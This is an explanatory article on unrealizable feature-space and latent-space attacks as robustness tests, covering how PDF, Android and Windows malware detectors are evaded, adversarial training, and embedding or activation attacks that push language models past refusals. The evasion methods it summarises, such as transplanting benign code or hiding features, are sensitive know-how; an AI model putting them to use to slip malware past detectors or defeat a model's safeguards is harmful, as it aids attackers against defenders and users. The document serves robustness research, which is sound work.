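# Unrealizable Feature-Space and Latent-Space Attacks as Worst-Case Robustness Tests

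## Real objects, feature vectors and attacks on each

A robustness test in machine learning measures how often a model fails when someone is trying to make it fail. An attacker might disguise a virus so that a malware detector passes it, or word a request so that a chatbot gives an answer its developers trained it to withhold. In many tests, the tester directly changes the numbers the model computes on, instead of producing an actual virus or request, and counts the failures. The test is a feature-space attack if those numbers describe an outside object such as a file, and is often called a latent-space attack if they come from the inner layers of a neural network.

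Such an attack can be unrealizable, meaning that no file an attacker could write and no prompt a user could type would give the model those numbers. Researchers have tested malware detectors this way for more than a decade and, more recently, language models. They disagree about what a defender can conclude when a model fails on numbers that no real input could produce.

### A malicious PDF, from file to score

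PDF malware is the most studied example because attackers used the format heavily in the early 2010s and researchers built many detectors for it. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) describes a PDF as a header, a body of objects, a table that gives each object's position, and a trailer that marks where the reader program should start. Keywords inside the objects determine what the program does with them. For example, /JavaScript introduces a script, and /OpenAction triggers an action when the user opens the document. A typical malicious PDF uses a script to exploit a flaw in the reader program and run the attacker's code.

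A learning-based detector handles the file $z$ in three steps. A parser pulls out the parts that matter for detection. A feature extractor $φ$ turns those parts into a feature vector $x = φ(z)$, a list of numbers of fixed length. A classifier $f$, trained on files labelled malicious or benign, turns the vector into a score $f(x)$, where zero or more means "malicious". The file belongs to the problem space, the set of real objects an attacker can produce, and the vector belongs to the feature space.

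Detectors differ a good deal in their choice of φ. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) compare several in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. SL2013 records the presence or absence of 6,087 structural paths, which are chains of references from the file's root object to another object. PDFRate uses 202 features, including the file's size, its author's name and counts of certain keywords. Each extractor discards nearly everything else about the file.

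An invented PDF malware detector with two features shows how an attack on feature vectors can fail to match a working attack on a real file. Let $j$ be the number of /JavaScript keywords in a file and $c$ the number of /Comment keywords, and let the score be $f = 2j - 0.5c - 0.5$. A malicious file with one script and no comments scores 1.5, so the detector flags it. Adding four comments lowers the score to −0.5, and the file passes. Setting $j$ to zero instead gives the same score with one change rather than four. Adding comments to a real file is easy, because the PDF format lets anyone append a new version with extra objects. But a tester who looks only at vectors and prefers small changes will set $j$ to zero, which removes the script that carried the attack.

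### Why a changed vector may match no working file

The inverse feature-mapping problem is to find a file that matches a changed feature vector. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) observe that φ is usually not one-to-one and does not cover the whole feature space, so several files can share a vector and some vectors match no file. Tong and colleagues give a simple example of a vector without a file. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file bigger, so a vector that records the new object and a smaller file size may not match any file an attacker could build.

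The modified file must also keep working as malware. Features for Android apps are usually 0-or-1 entries for things like permissions and calls to system functions. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing an entry from 0 to 1 requires adding the corresponding code, while changing it from 1 to 0 may require deleting code the malware depends on. Windows programs are at least as hard to modify. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that existing methods readily produce adversarial features, but that it is hard to find a matching file that keeps its format, runs and remains harmful.

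Even a change that an attacker can make rarely produces exactly the intended feature vector. Adding one system call to an app requires adding valid parameters and importing its dependencies, which can alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra alterations side-effect features, written η, so an attacker who wants the vector $x + δ$ gets $x + δ + η$. Side effects follow no particular direction and can push the detector's score either way. In preliminary experiments on a refined version of Drebin, a standard Android feature set, *PAD* (2023) found that side effects did not notably weaken attacks.

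A realizable attack changes the object itself while keeping the behaviour the attacker wants. Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone proposing such an attack to specify which edits the attacker can make, which behaviour must survive them, whether the result would look genuine to a human analyst, and whether it would survive routine clean-up such as removing unused code. Some attacks meet these demands by editing real objects directly, so they never need to invert the feature map φ. Maiorca and colleagues describe a genetic algorithm that inserts and deletes parts of a real PDF, queries the detector with each variant, and executes the variants to check that they are still malicious. Their survey includes eleven studies of evading PDF detectors, published between 2012 and 2019, and four of these changed only feature values and produced no PDF.

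### Searching with gradients

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), one of those four studies, describes a method that is still the basic recipe. It uses the gradient of the score, which gives how fast the score would change if each feature changed slightly. The search starts at the feature vector of a malicious file, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. If a step goes beyond the permitted distance from the start, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when further steps no longer lower the score.

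The perturbation budget is the largest change the test allows, written ε when it is a distance. Biggio and colleagues measured it as the number of keywords added to a file, allowed the search only to add keywords, and tried budgets of up to 50. With the detector set to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files, adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got malware past a linear classifier, which scores a file by a weighted sum of its features. Neural networks looked much harder to evade at first because of a weakness in the test. Far from the decision boundary, their scores were so flat that the gradient was close to zero and the search could not make progress. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical benign files, evasion rose sharply.

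Gradient-based search also treats features as continuous, but keyword counts are whole numbers, so the search passes through points such as "2.4 comments" and has to end at a nearby whole-number vector. Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to turn their keyword features back into PDFs. Maiorca and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on that paper, later acknowledged in a survey that the study never did so. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov did build the files in an attack on PDFRate, by writing the chosen features after the end-of-file marker. A detector that parsed files as Adobe Reader does would ignore anything placed there.

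A budget limits the search and also stands in for the requirement that the malware still work, which the vector alone cannot express. This assumes that small changes preserve function. Tong and colleagues show that the size of a change is only loosely related to whether it preserves function. An attacker can insert any number of instructions that do nothing, which moves the vector a long way without affecting function, while deleting a single script tag is a tiny change that may disable the attack.

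Two numbers usually summarise the outcome of a test. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack gets the behaviour it seeks. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a detector catches 100 malicious files, and an attack with one attempt per file gets 30 of them through, the attack success rate is 30% and the robust accuracy on those files is 70%. Both numbers are hard to interpret unless the attack and its budget are also reported. The competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025), for instance, scores Android detectors against feature-space attacks that may alter 25, 50 or 100 of 1,461,078 entries, and has a separate track in which the attacker must modify real apps. Realizable attacks can also have high success rates. McFadden and colleagues report a mean of 78.8% across seven Android detectors for an attack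 that transplants code from benign apps into malware.

### Training on the worst case

The same search can also serve the defender. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs, or internal states, that someone has altered to make it fail. Its standard form is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $y$ is the correct label for $x$, and $θ$ denotes the model's parameters. The loss $L$ is large when the model's answer is wrong. $B(x)$ is the set of perturbed vectors that the test permits, often every point within distance ε of $x$. The inner maximization searches $B(x)$ for the vector with the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, averaged over the data. In practice, training alternates between the two, taking a few gradient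 steps to build the attack and then one to improve the model.

The model learns to withstand only changes drawn from $B(x)$. McFadden and colleagues note that for malware this set typically holds changes that preserve the program's function. Finding such changes takes a lot of computation because the inner search has to run again for each batch of training data. Even with attacks that need little computation, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) put the computation needed for adversarial training at 8 to 10 times that of ordinary training.

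### Why researchers attack the numbers

Their paper, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, also gives the clearest measure of how much longer realistic attacks take. In its comparison of attacks on text, botnet and malware classifiers, the realistic ones took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones. The range is wide partly because "realistic" covers different things. At the low end, both attacks edit text, whereas the high end compares a feature-space attack with a problem-space attack on Windows malware. Projected gradient descent, the step-and-move-back search described above, took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that modifies actual program files took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, one machine making 100,000 training examples one after another would need a little over three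 minutes with the first method and about 52 days with the second.

Realistic attacks take longer to run and are also harder to build. Projected gradient descent is available in standard software libraries and works on any model with usable gradients, whatever its input features represent. For a realistic attack, someone has to devise edits for one kind of object and check that each edit keeps the object working. An attack on malware also has to run inside an isolated machine so that the tester does not infect their own system. Edits to real objects usually give no gradient to follow, so the attacker has to search by trial and error. Tong and colleagues observe that essentially every successful method for making models robust assumes an attacker who changes features directly.

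### Prompts, embeddings and activations

A language model has its own version of φ. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its token embedding. Each layer computes new vectors, called hidden activations, from the previous layer's output, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. A user can change only the text, but a tester with access to the model's internals can change the embeddings or activations directly.

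As with malware, attacks on a language model are easier to search for in a continuous space than among real inputs. Suppose an attacker may append 20 tokens to a prompt, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible endings, and no gradient leads smoothly from one token to the next. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) argues that this discrete search takes too much computation to repeat throughout training. It proposes letting the attacker move each token's embedding anywhere within a small distance ε, where gradient search works well.

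Almost no points within that distance are token embeddings, because a vocabulary supplies only a finite list of points in a continuous space that typically has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *MixAT* (2025), which trains on both kinds of attack, notes that altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any tokens. The attacker also can't count on the attack still working after rounding to the nearest real token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that an optimised embedding was often farther from its nearest real tokens than the attack could tolerate.

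Some hidden activations likewise cannot be produced by any prompt. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing requests. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. Prompts yield only isolated points, so nearly any shift misses them all. The proof covers exact matches, and experiments are needed to show whether some prompt comes close enough to have the same effect.

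A malware feature extractor maps many files to the same vector, whereas a language model almost surely gives different prompts different activations. Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier proof of this result. An activation that comes from a prompt therefore identifies that prompt. In both systems, many vectors don't correspond to any real input.

The budget matters even more here than it does for malware. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can almost always produce any output from some input embedding. In principle, an attacker with unlimited control of the embeddings could therefore make any such model produce any sentence, however well its developers had trained it. Every model would fail a test that put no limit on the change to the embeddings, so the test could not show which models are more robust.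 The paper cautions that the result does not carry over directly to prompts.

### Upper bound or wrong measure

Some researchers treat feature-space attacks as a cautious upper bound on real attacks. They reason that an attacker who can set the feature values freely can do everything a real attacker can and more, so a model that withstands the first should withstand the second. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that a real attack on an object can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints derived from the real ones. Let the reachable set $R(x)$ be the feature vectors of all the objects a real attacker could make from $x$. The reasoning holds if $B(x)$ contains all of $R(x)$ and the tester can trust the search when it finds no attack.

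Critics argue that these attacks measure the wrong thing. Dyrmishi and colleagues hold that traditional attacks such as projected gradient descent cannot properly assess robustness in many domains, because the examples they produce don't correspond to any real object. Mishra and colleagues make a similar argument about language models, and warn against treating the ease of steering a model by changing its internal state as evidence that a prompt could do the same. A model may score badly because of inputs that nobody can send. It may also score well because the test misses real attacks outside $B(x)$, as when a malware author adds a thousand harmless comments to a file and the test allowed only fifty.

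## Three conditions for a feature-space test to bound real risk

The upper-bound argument compares the vectors a real attacker can reach, $R(x)$, with the vectors a test allows, $B(x)$. A feature-space result limits real risk, in the way its defenders intend, when three conditions hold:

1. Containment: $B(x)$ includes every vector in $R(x)$.
2. Search: the tester finds the worst vector in $B(x)$, or proves a limit on how bad it can be.
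3. Labels: every vector in $B(x)$ should keep the label that $x$ had.

Containment guarantees that real risk is no greater than worst-case feature-space risk, and the argument depends on this inequality. Search determines whether a tester can measure the feature-space risk, and labels determine whether an accurate model could ever make it small.

### The inequality

Let $L(v)$ be the model's loss at the vector $v$, computed with the correct label of $x$. Suppose that containment holds, and let $r$ be the vector in $R(x)$ with the highest loss. Since $r$ is also in $B(x)$, the highest loss over $B(x)$ is at least $L(r)$:

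$$\max_{v\in R(x)} L(v)\;\le\;\max_{v\in B(x)} L(v)$$

For any model and any features, if the model still classifies correctly at the worst vector in $B(x)$, no real attack on $x$ can succeed. If the model fails there, a real attack may or may not exist, because that vector may lie in the part of $B(x)$ that no real object maps to.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does, and their proof relies on containment. Suppose, for contradiction, that some sequence of edits gets a malicious app past the detector but no permitted change to its feature vector does. Each edit shifts the vector, and the shifts add up to one total change. The real attacker may face requirements with no counterpart in feature space, such as keeping the program to a size typical of benign apps, but Pierazzi and colleagues derive all their feature-space constraints from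 the real ones. Any change that meets the real constraints therefore meets the feature-space ones, so the test did permit the total change, which contradicts the assumption. Because containment follows from this derivation, it isn't guaranteed for a tester who instead borrows a budget of 50 changes from an earlier paper.

If the loss is 1 when an attack on an input succeeds and 0 when it doesn't, the inequality carries over to success rates, with a correction for inputs where containment fails. Where containment holds, a successful real attack implies a successful one in $B(x)$. Each remaining input adds at most one more successful real attack. The real attack success rate is therefore at most the true rate over $B$ plus the share of inputs that lack containment. If the true rate over $B$ is 5%, and 10% of the malicious files have some real variant outside $B$, the real rate could be as high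 as 15%.

In practice the tester rarely knows the highest loss over $B(x)$. The tester knows the loss at $\hat{x}$, the vector where an attack algorithm happened to stop. Since $\hat{x}$ lies in $B(x)$, two things are true:

$$L(\hat{x})\;\le\;\max_{v\in B(x)} L(v)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{v\in R(x)} L(v)\;\le\;\max_{v\in B(x)} L(v)$$

The loss a search finds in $B(x)$ and the loss a real attacker can reach in $R(x)$ are both at most the maximum loss over $B(x)$, but neither bounds the other. A weak search can stop at a low loss while a real attacker reaches a high one, so a failed search doesn't show that real attacks will fail, even when $B(x)$ contains $R(x)$. With containment, a proof that the loss never exceeds a number $U$ anywhere in $B(x)$ does bound real attacks, because the loss over $R(x)$ can't exceed $U$ either. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) offers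 a proof of robustness for detectors whose score never falls when features increase.

A similar caution applies to successful attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a feature-space attack which lowers the detector's score as far as the constraints allow is always at least as strong as the real attack built from it. This doesn't hold for attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, as they do in tests that look for the smallest successful change, because side effects may push the object back across the boundary.

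### A worked example with five features

Consider a detector that records five yes-or-no features of a program. The malware needs features $a$ and $b$ to work. Features $c$, $d$ and $e$ are harmless content that the attacker can add. The malware has the vector (1,1,0,0,0), a benign file has the vector (0,0,0,0,0), and a positive score means "malicious". The defender is choosing between two rules:

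$$\text{Rule 1: } 4a+b-c-d-e-1.5\qquad\qquad \text{Rule 2: } 2a+2b-c-d-e-1.5$$

Without an attack, both rules classify both files correctly. The malware scores 3.5 under rule 1 and 2.5 under rule 2, and the benign file scores −1.5 under both.

Suppose the test allows any one feature to flip. Flipping $a$ lowers rule 1's score to −0.5, so rule 1 fails. Rule 2's score never drops below 0.5, so it passes, and a defender who trusted the test would choose it. The real attacker leaves $a$ and $b$ alone and adds $c$, $d$ and $e$. The modified malware scores 0.5 under rule 1, which still catches it, and −0.5 under rule 2, which lets it through. The test ranked the rules in the wrong order because it counted a change that would break the malware and left out the changes the attacker would make.

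Raising the budget doesn't help. Two flips are enough to turn the malware's vector into the benign file's, but the attacker's best move takes three. A three-flip test includes every real move, but it also includes the benign file's vector, (0,0,0,0,0). No rule can call that vector both malicious, to pass the test, and benign, to be accurate.

| Test set | Number of vectors | Lowest score, rule 1 | Lowest score, rule 2 | Includes every real move | Includes the benign file |
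|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 flip | 6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | no | no |
| Any 2 flips | 16 | −1.5 | −1.5 | no | yes |
| Any 3 flips | 26 | −2.5 | −2.5 | yes | yes |
| Up to 3 flips, with $a$ and $b$ fixed | 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | yes | no |

Fixing $a$ and $b$ makes the three-flip test exact, because its eight vectors are the eight that the attacker can reach. A poor search can still miss an evasion. The malware scores 0.5 under rule 2 with two additions and evades it with a third, so stopping the search at two would make rule 2 look robust.

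The test is also exact only for this attacker. If someone could hide $b$ from the feature extractor while keeping the program working, the vector (1,0,1,1,1) would become reachable, and rule 1 would give it −0.5. Some attackers only add content, and *More Is Never Less* (2026) builds an Android malware detector to resist them. But *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) also removes features from working Android malware by encrypting strings, renaming classes and calling system functions indirectly. Testers therefore need to check, for each detector, whether a given feature is conserved.

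### Side effects push real attacks out of the ball

Even with the right features held fixed, a test won't bound real risk if the budget for the others is too small. Side-effect features, the extra changes that come with a real edit, make it easy to set the budget too low. In Pierazzi and colleagues' account, an attacker first follows the gradient to a promising vector. That vector usually falls outside the region that working apps occupy, which may consist of several disconnected areas. The attacker must then move to a point inside the region, and the side effects are the difference between the two points.

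An attacker generally can't work out this difference beforehand, and it can vary between apps even for the same piece of code. In the five-feature example, suppose that adding $c$ always brought in $d$. An attacker who tried to add only $c$ would end up at (1,1,1,1,0), two flips from the start, so the one-flip test would miss it.

Scano and colleagues measured side effects in an attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which copies slices of code from benign apps into malware. The attack guards each slice with a condition that is always false, so the code never runs, but a detector that reads the file still registers it. To predict side effects, the attack first inserts each slice into a nearly empty app and records which features appear. Scano and colleagues ran it against Drebin and against Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weight more evenly over the features so that an attacker must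 change more of them. The predicted number of changed features averaged 5.0 against Drebin and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the finished apps averaged 20.7 and 26.6. The difference came from supporting classes that the transplanting software imported along with the slices. A test that allows 10 changed features would cover the average planned attack on Drebin but not the average finished one.

These counts may overstate the gap for working apps. Scano and colleagues report them for the attack after a first repair to its published code, and all 50 apps they ran from that version crashed. A second repair removed unneeded framework classes and got all 50 running, but it may also have removed some of the extra features.

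More selective edits can have almost no side effects. Scano and colleagues argue that side effects can be computed in advance, at least for edits that insert or hide a single item such as a permission or a web address, though Pierazzi and colleagues considered this generally infeasible. Scano and colleagues build a table $E$ with a column for each available edit and a row for each feature. An entry is 1 if the edit makes the feature appear, −1 if it makes it disappear and 0 otherwise. If $t$ marks which edits the attacker uses, the new vector is $x + Et$, clipped to the allowed range. For Drebin, string matching is enough to fill in the table.

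Such a table lets the attacker account for side effects during the search. Scano and colleagues illustrate this with a three-feature app. Hiding the second feature looks like the best single edit because that feature has the largest weight. But the edit also inserts the third feature, whose weight cancels the gain. Once the search uses $E$, it picks the first edit instead. The search budget counts edits, so changing several features at once can still count as one edit.

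With these edits, the feature-space test gave a tight bound on the real attack. Scano and colleagues compared their attack with a worst-case baseline that changes individual entries of the vector with no side effects. Both attacks always succeeded, and both needed an average of 1.0 changed features against Drebin and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. Of the 50 real apps they tested for function, 46 behaved like the originals, and they traced the other four failures to faults in the tools. So a feature-space attack exaggerates the threat to Drebin if the real attacker has to transplant whole slices of code, which takes many more changes than the baseline, but not if the attacker can edit single items, which takes no more.

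Counting changed features can also mislead because the count doesn't measure how hard an attack is to carry out. Pierazzi and colleagues found that Sec-SVM forced their attack to change more features, but every app the attack managed to build still evaded Sec-SVM. Modifying the code usually took under 100 seconds per app, and the resulting apps looked much like those that had evaded the ordinary detector. The researchers conclude that measuring robustness by the number of feature changes allowed overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

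*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) goes further and finds it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes in the defender's features, or even start from a file like those in the training data. They care about the defender's features only when that helps them, and skilled ones already encrypt their programs and vary the decryption code. If this is right, $R(x)$ may extend well beyond any small ball around $x$. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured one such case on Windows malware, where a real attack moved the feature vectors further than feature-space attacks did, and in different directions.

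### A stronger search on the same defences

The search for attacks can also fail badly, even when everyone agrees on the test set. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) re-examined eight Android malware detectors, most of which had some defence against evasion. PAD-SMA, from the *PAD* paper, was the most robust on earlier evidence. It pairs a malware classifier with a second network that flags suspicious inputs, and adversarial training hardens both. Earlier tests had run 15 gradient-based attacks on it with no limit on the number of changes, and none had succeeded more than 16.55% of the time.

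The re-evaluation began with a flaw in how testers turn the fractions from a gradient search back into zeros and ones. The usual methods round at 0.5 or at random, which erases most of the changes made by attacks that spread many small changes over many features. With the better of these methods, one well-known attack of this kind evaded an undefended network only 49.45% of the time, making the network look robust to about half of the attempts. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead order the features by how far the attack moved them, set them to 0 or 1 one at a time, and stop as soon as the detector calls the file benign. With this method, the same attack succeeded every time.

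Their own attack, σ-binary, goes further by looking for a small number of changes from the start. The number of changed features has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with a smooth stand-in:

$$\tilde d(\delta)=\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

$δ_i$ is the change to feature $i$, and $σ$ is a small constant. Each term is zero for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for one that has changed by much more than $\sqrt{σ}$, so the sum is roughly the number of changed features. The attack minimises this sum together with a penalty for detection by either network. Once the search converges, the attack varies its target distance past the decision boundary, which helps it find solutions that still work after rounding.

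The table gives, for four of the detectors, the share of malicious apps that evaded detection within 10 changes, within 50 changes and with no limit on changes. The AT-rFGSM detector was adversarially trained on one type of attack, and AT-MaxMA on a mixture of attacks.

| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
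| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

For PAD-SMA, the unlimited figure rose from below 16.55% to 94.56%. Much of that increase didn't require the new attack, since older attacks reached 79.90% when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran them for 10,000 steps with the new rounding and settings tuned to each defence. They made these changes together, so the comparison with the earlier tests doesn't show how much each contributed.

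The attacker's knowledge of the defence made an even larger difference. When σ-binary targeted only PAD-SMA's classifier, it succeeded 3.32% of the time, because PAD-SMA's second network flagged nearly all of the results. When it targeted both networks, it succeeded 94.56% of the time. The detector and the permitted changes were the same in both runs, so a tester who had run only the first would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness.

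The detectors used 10,000 features, so there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten of them to change, too many to try. A stronger search can only raise the estimate of the worst case, so even the 36.34% for ten changes is a lower bound.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi studied only feature-space attacks, so these figures don't measure how often real malware would get through. The ranking of the defences also depends on how many features the attacker is allowed to change. AT-MaxMA does best at 10 and 50 changes, and PAD-SMA does slightly better with no limit. Someone choosing between them would need to know how many features a real attacker changes, which is again a question of containment.

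### Labels and the cost of a large test set

In the column with no limit on changes, an altered vector may also no longer deserve its malware label. If every feature may change in either direction, $B(x)$ contains the vector of every benign app, including those the detector correctly passes. A perfect search would then always succeed, whatever the defence. On that reading, the earlier result for PAD-SMA was far below the true worst case, and even 94.56% is below it. The result would be weak evidence of how well PAD-SMA resists an attacker who has to keep the malware working.

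The inequality doesn't depend on labels, so it still holds when $B(x)$ includes benign vectors. But its right-hand side is then large for every accurate model, so the defender can't use it to tell which model is safer. Adversarial training on such a set also teaches the model to call benign vectors malicious. Many other vectors in $B(x)$ belong to no file and so have no true label. Requiring the model to call them malicious can still reduce accuracy if it pulls the decision boundary towards real benign files.

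The re-evaluation's results fit this account. Without any attack, the undefended network wrongly flagged 3.13% of benign apps, compared with 6.45% for AT-rFGSM, 9.61% for AT-MaxMA and 10.43% for PAD-SMA. The three defended detectors also missed less malware than the undefended network, which suggests that adversarial training moved the boundary towards the benign side. The study didn't test whether vectors with the wrong label caused the shift, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute part of PAD-SMA's higher false-positive rate to a bias in its second network.

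The labels can also fail for a reason that no choice of test set would fix. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) considers malware that an attacker can modify until its features match those of a benign file. The features are then too weak to separate the two, and no learning algorithm can help. The paper splits the damage from an attack into a part due to the features and a part due to the learning. Let $E$ be a classifier's error on ordinary data and $E_a$ its error under attack. Let $f^*$ be the best classifier for ordinary data, and $f'$ the best one for data that includes the attacks. Then

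$$E_a(f^*)-E(f^*)=\underbrace{E_a(f')-E(f^*)}_{\text{features}}+\underbrace{E_a(f^*)-E_a(f')}_{\text{learning}}$$

In the five-feature example, suppose malware and benign files are equally common and the defender starts with rule 2, which makes no errors on ordinary data. The attacker's three additions make rule 2 miss all the malware, which raises its error to one half. Switching to rule 1 brings the error back to zero, so all the added error came from the learning. If the attacker could also remove $a$ and $b$ without breaking the malware, it could make the malware's vector identical to the benign file's. Every rule would then have an error of at least one half, all the added error would come from the features, and the three-flip test would correctly fail every rule.

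### Contained, overlapping and inside

The meaning of a feature-space result depends on how the two sets relate. Suppose first that $B(x)$ contains $R(x)$. Then a proof that the model is correct throughout $B(x)$ covers every real attack on $x$, but a successful feature-space attack may use a vector that no real object has.

If the sets only partly overlap, neither a pass nor a failure shows whether a real attack would succeed. The one-flip test in the example shares four vectors with the attacker's set, including the unmodified malware. It adds two that the attacker can't use and omits four that the attacker can. Tests with a small fixed budget on malware features probably often overlap only partly with the attacker's set, because they let the search delete features the malware needs but don't let it add enough of the features the malware can carry. Enlarging the set of vectors a test searches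 doesn't always bring it closer to containing the attacker's set, since the attacker may be unable to reach any of the new vectors.

When $B(x)$ lies inside $R(x)$, the inequality reverses, and the worst loss over $B(x)$ is at most the worst loss over $R(x)$. Every successful attack then corresponds to a real object, but a pass is no evidence of robustness to attacks the test left out. If the tester in the example allowed only one of $c$, $d$ and $e$, rule 2's lowest score would be 1.5, which would look comfortably safe. Tests that modify real files are also of this type because they try a particular list of edits, and an attacker may know others.

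Whether a set lies inside $R(x)$ can depend on the defender's other tools. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss an attack by Grosse and colleagues that adds up to 20 entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. The additions leave the app's behaviour unchanged, so they look reachable. But a defender who strips unused permissions before classifying would remove them, so vectors that relied on them would no longer be reachable in practice.

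Ideally, the test would permit exactly the perturbations that real attacks can produce. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) defines its permitted perturbations as those produced by manipulations that preserve the malicious function. The definition is correct, but using it requires a complete list of such manipulations, and nobody has one for general malware.

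Without that list, a tester can still learn something about containment by collecting working variants of $x$, running the feature extractor on each, and checking whether any lands outside $B(x)$. One that does shows that containment fails, but finding none doesn't show that it holds. To establish containment, the tester has to reason about the kinds of edits the attacker can make. Suppose the detector uses yes-or-no features and the attacker's edits, including their side effects, only turn features on. Then a test that lets any number of features turn on, and none turn off, contains every vector the attacker can reach. The labels stay correct as long as no benign file has all the features of the malware plus others. But the test allows $2^n$ vectors when $n$ features are off in $x$, so the tester needs a very good search or a proof.

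## Conserved features: limiting the attack to what malware can change

In the five-feature example, holding $a$ and $b$ fixed made the feature-space test match the real attacker exactly. Tong and colleagues applied the same idea to working PDF malware in a study published in its final form in 2019. They call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malicious function, and they train detectors against an attacker who must leave such features unchanged. They also test whether a feature-space attack is a good substitute for a real one. They harden a detector on altered feature vectors, attack it with real PDFs, and compare it with a detector hardened on the real attack.

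### Four detectors and an attack that builds files

All four detectors in the study are support vector machines, which score a file by how far its vector lies from a learned boundary. SL2013 and its successor Hidost use a PDF's structural paths as features. Hidost merges paths with the same or similar meaning, so it has 961 features, compared with 6,087 for SL2013. The other two are versions of PDFRate, a content-based detector, and use the 135 features that its developers documented publicly. PDFRate-R keeps these as real numbers, while PDFRate-B reduces each one to zero or non-zero.

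For the real attack, Tong and colleagues used EvadeML, which Xu, Qi and Evans built in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016) to imitate an attacker who sees a detector's score but not its workings. EvadeML starts by making 48 randomly altered copies of a malicious PDF. Each object in the file has a 10% chance of changing. A change deletes the object, replaces it with an object from a benign PDF, or inserts such an object after it.

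EvadeML then checks whether each copy still works by opening it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a real PDF reader, and logging the network activity. A copy passes if it tries to reach the same internet addresses as the original. EvadeML keeps the working copies that the detector scores as most benign and alters them again. It stops when a working copy gets past the detector or after 20 generations.

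Xu and colleagues ran EvadeML on 500 malicious PDFs and evaded both target detectors with all of them. On a desktop computer, this took just under six days for PDFRate and about two for the detector that Tong and colleagues call SL2013. When Tong and colleagues repeated the attack on SL2013, it failed on 16% of the files. They traced the difference to a bug that had made EvadeML evaluate the wrong feature vectors.

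Tong and colleagues put 400 of the same 500 files in the training data and kept the other 100 as test seeds, the starting points for EvadeML's attacks on the trained detectors. A detector's robustness to EvadeML is the share of these 100 seeds for which EvadeML fails to produce a working PDF that the detector classifies as benign.

### Training on vectors, testing on files

The feature-space attack starts from the vector $x_M$ of a malicious file and looks for a vector $x$ that minimises

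$$Q(x)=f(x)+\lambda\sum_i (x_i-x_{M,i})^2$$

The first term is the detector's score, and a lower score means the sample looks more benign. The second adds a penalty for every change, which replaces the fixed budget of other tests. With yes-or-no features, each flip adds a penalty of $λ$, so at $λ = 0.005$ a flip is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. The search, which uses no files or sandbox, picks one feature at a time at random, changes it if that lowers the total, and stops when no single change helps. It then repeats from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

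The researchers harden the detector by retraining it in a loop. They first train it on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign PDFs. The attack then produces an altered vector for each malicious training file, and the researchers add these vectors to the data, labelled malicious, and retrain. The loop ends when the attack finds nothing new or after a set number of rounds.

The comparison detectors went through the same loop with EvadeML as the attack, but with only 40 of the training seeds, because the sandbox is slow. With 48 copies of each seed over 20 generations, one round could require 38,400 sandbox runs. That would take about a day and a half at the 1,000 runs per hour that Xu and colleagues achieved with 16 virtual machines, and SL2013 needed ten rounds.

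The table gives robustness to EvadeML on the 100 test seeds.

| Detector | No hardening | Hardened on feature-space attack | Hardened on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | 100% | 100% (no retraining needed) |

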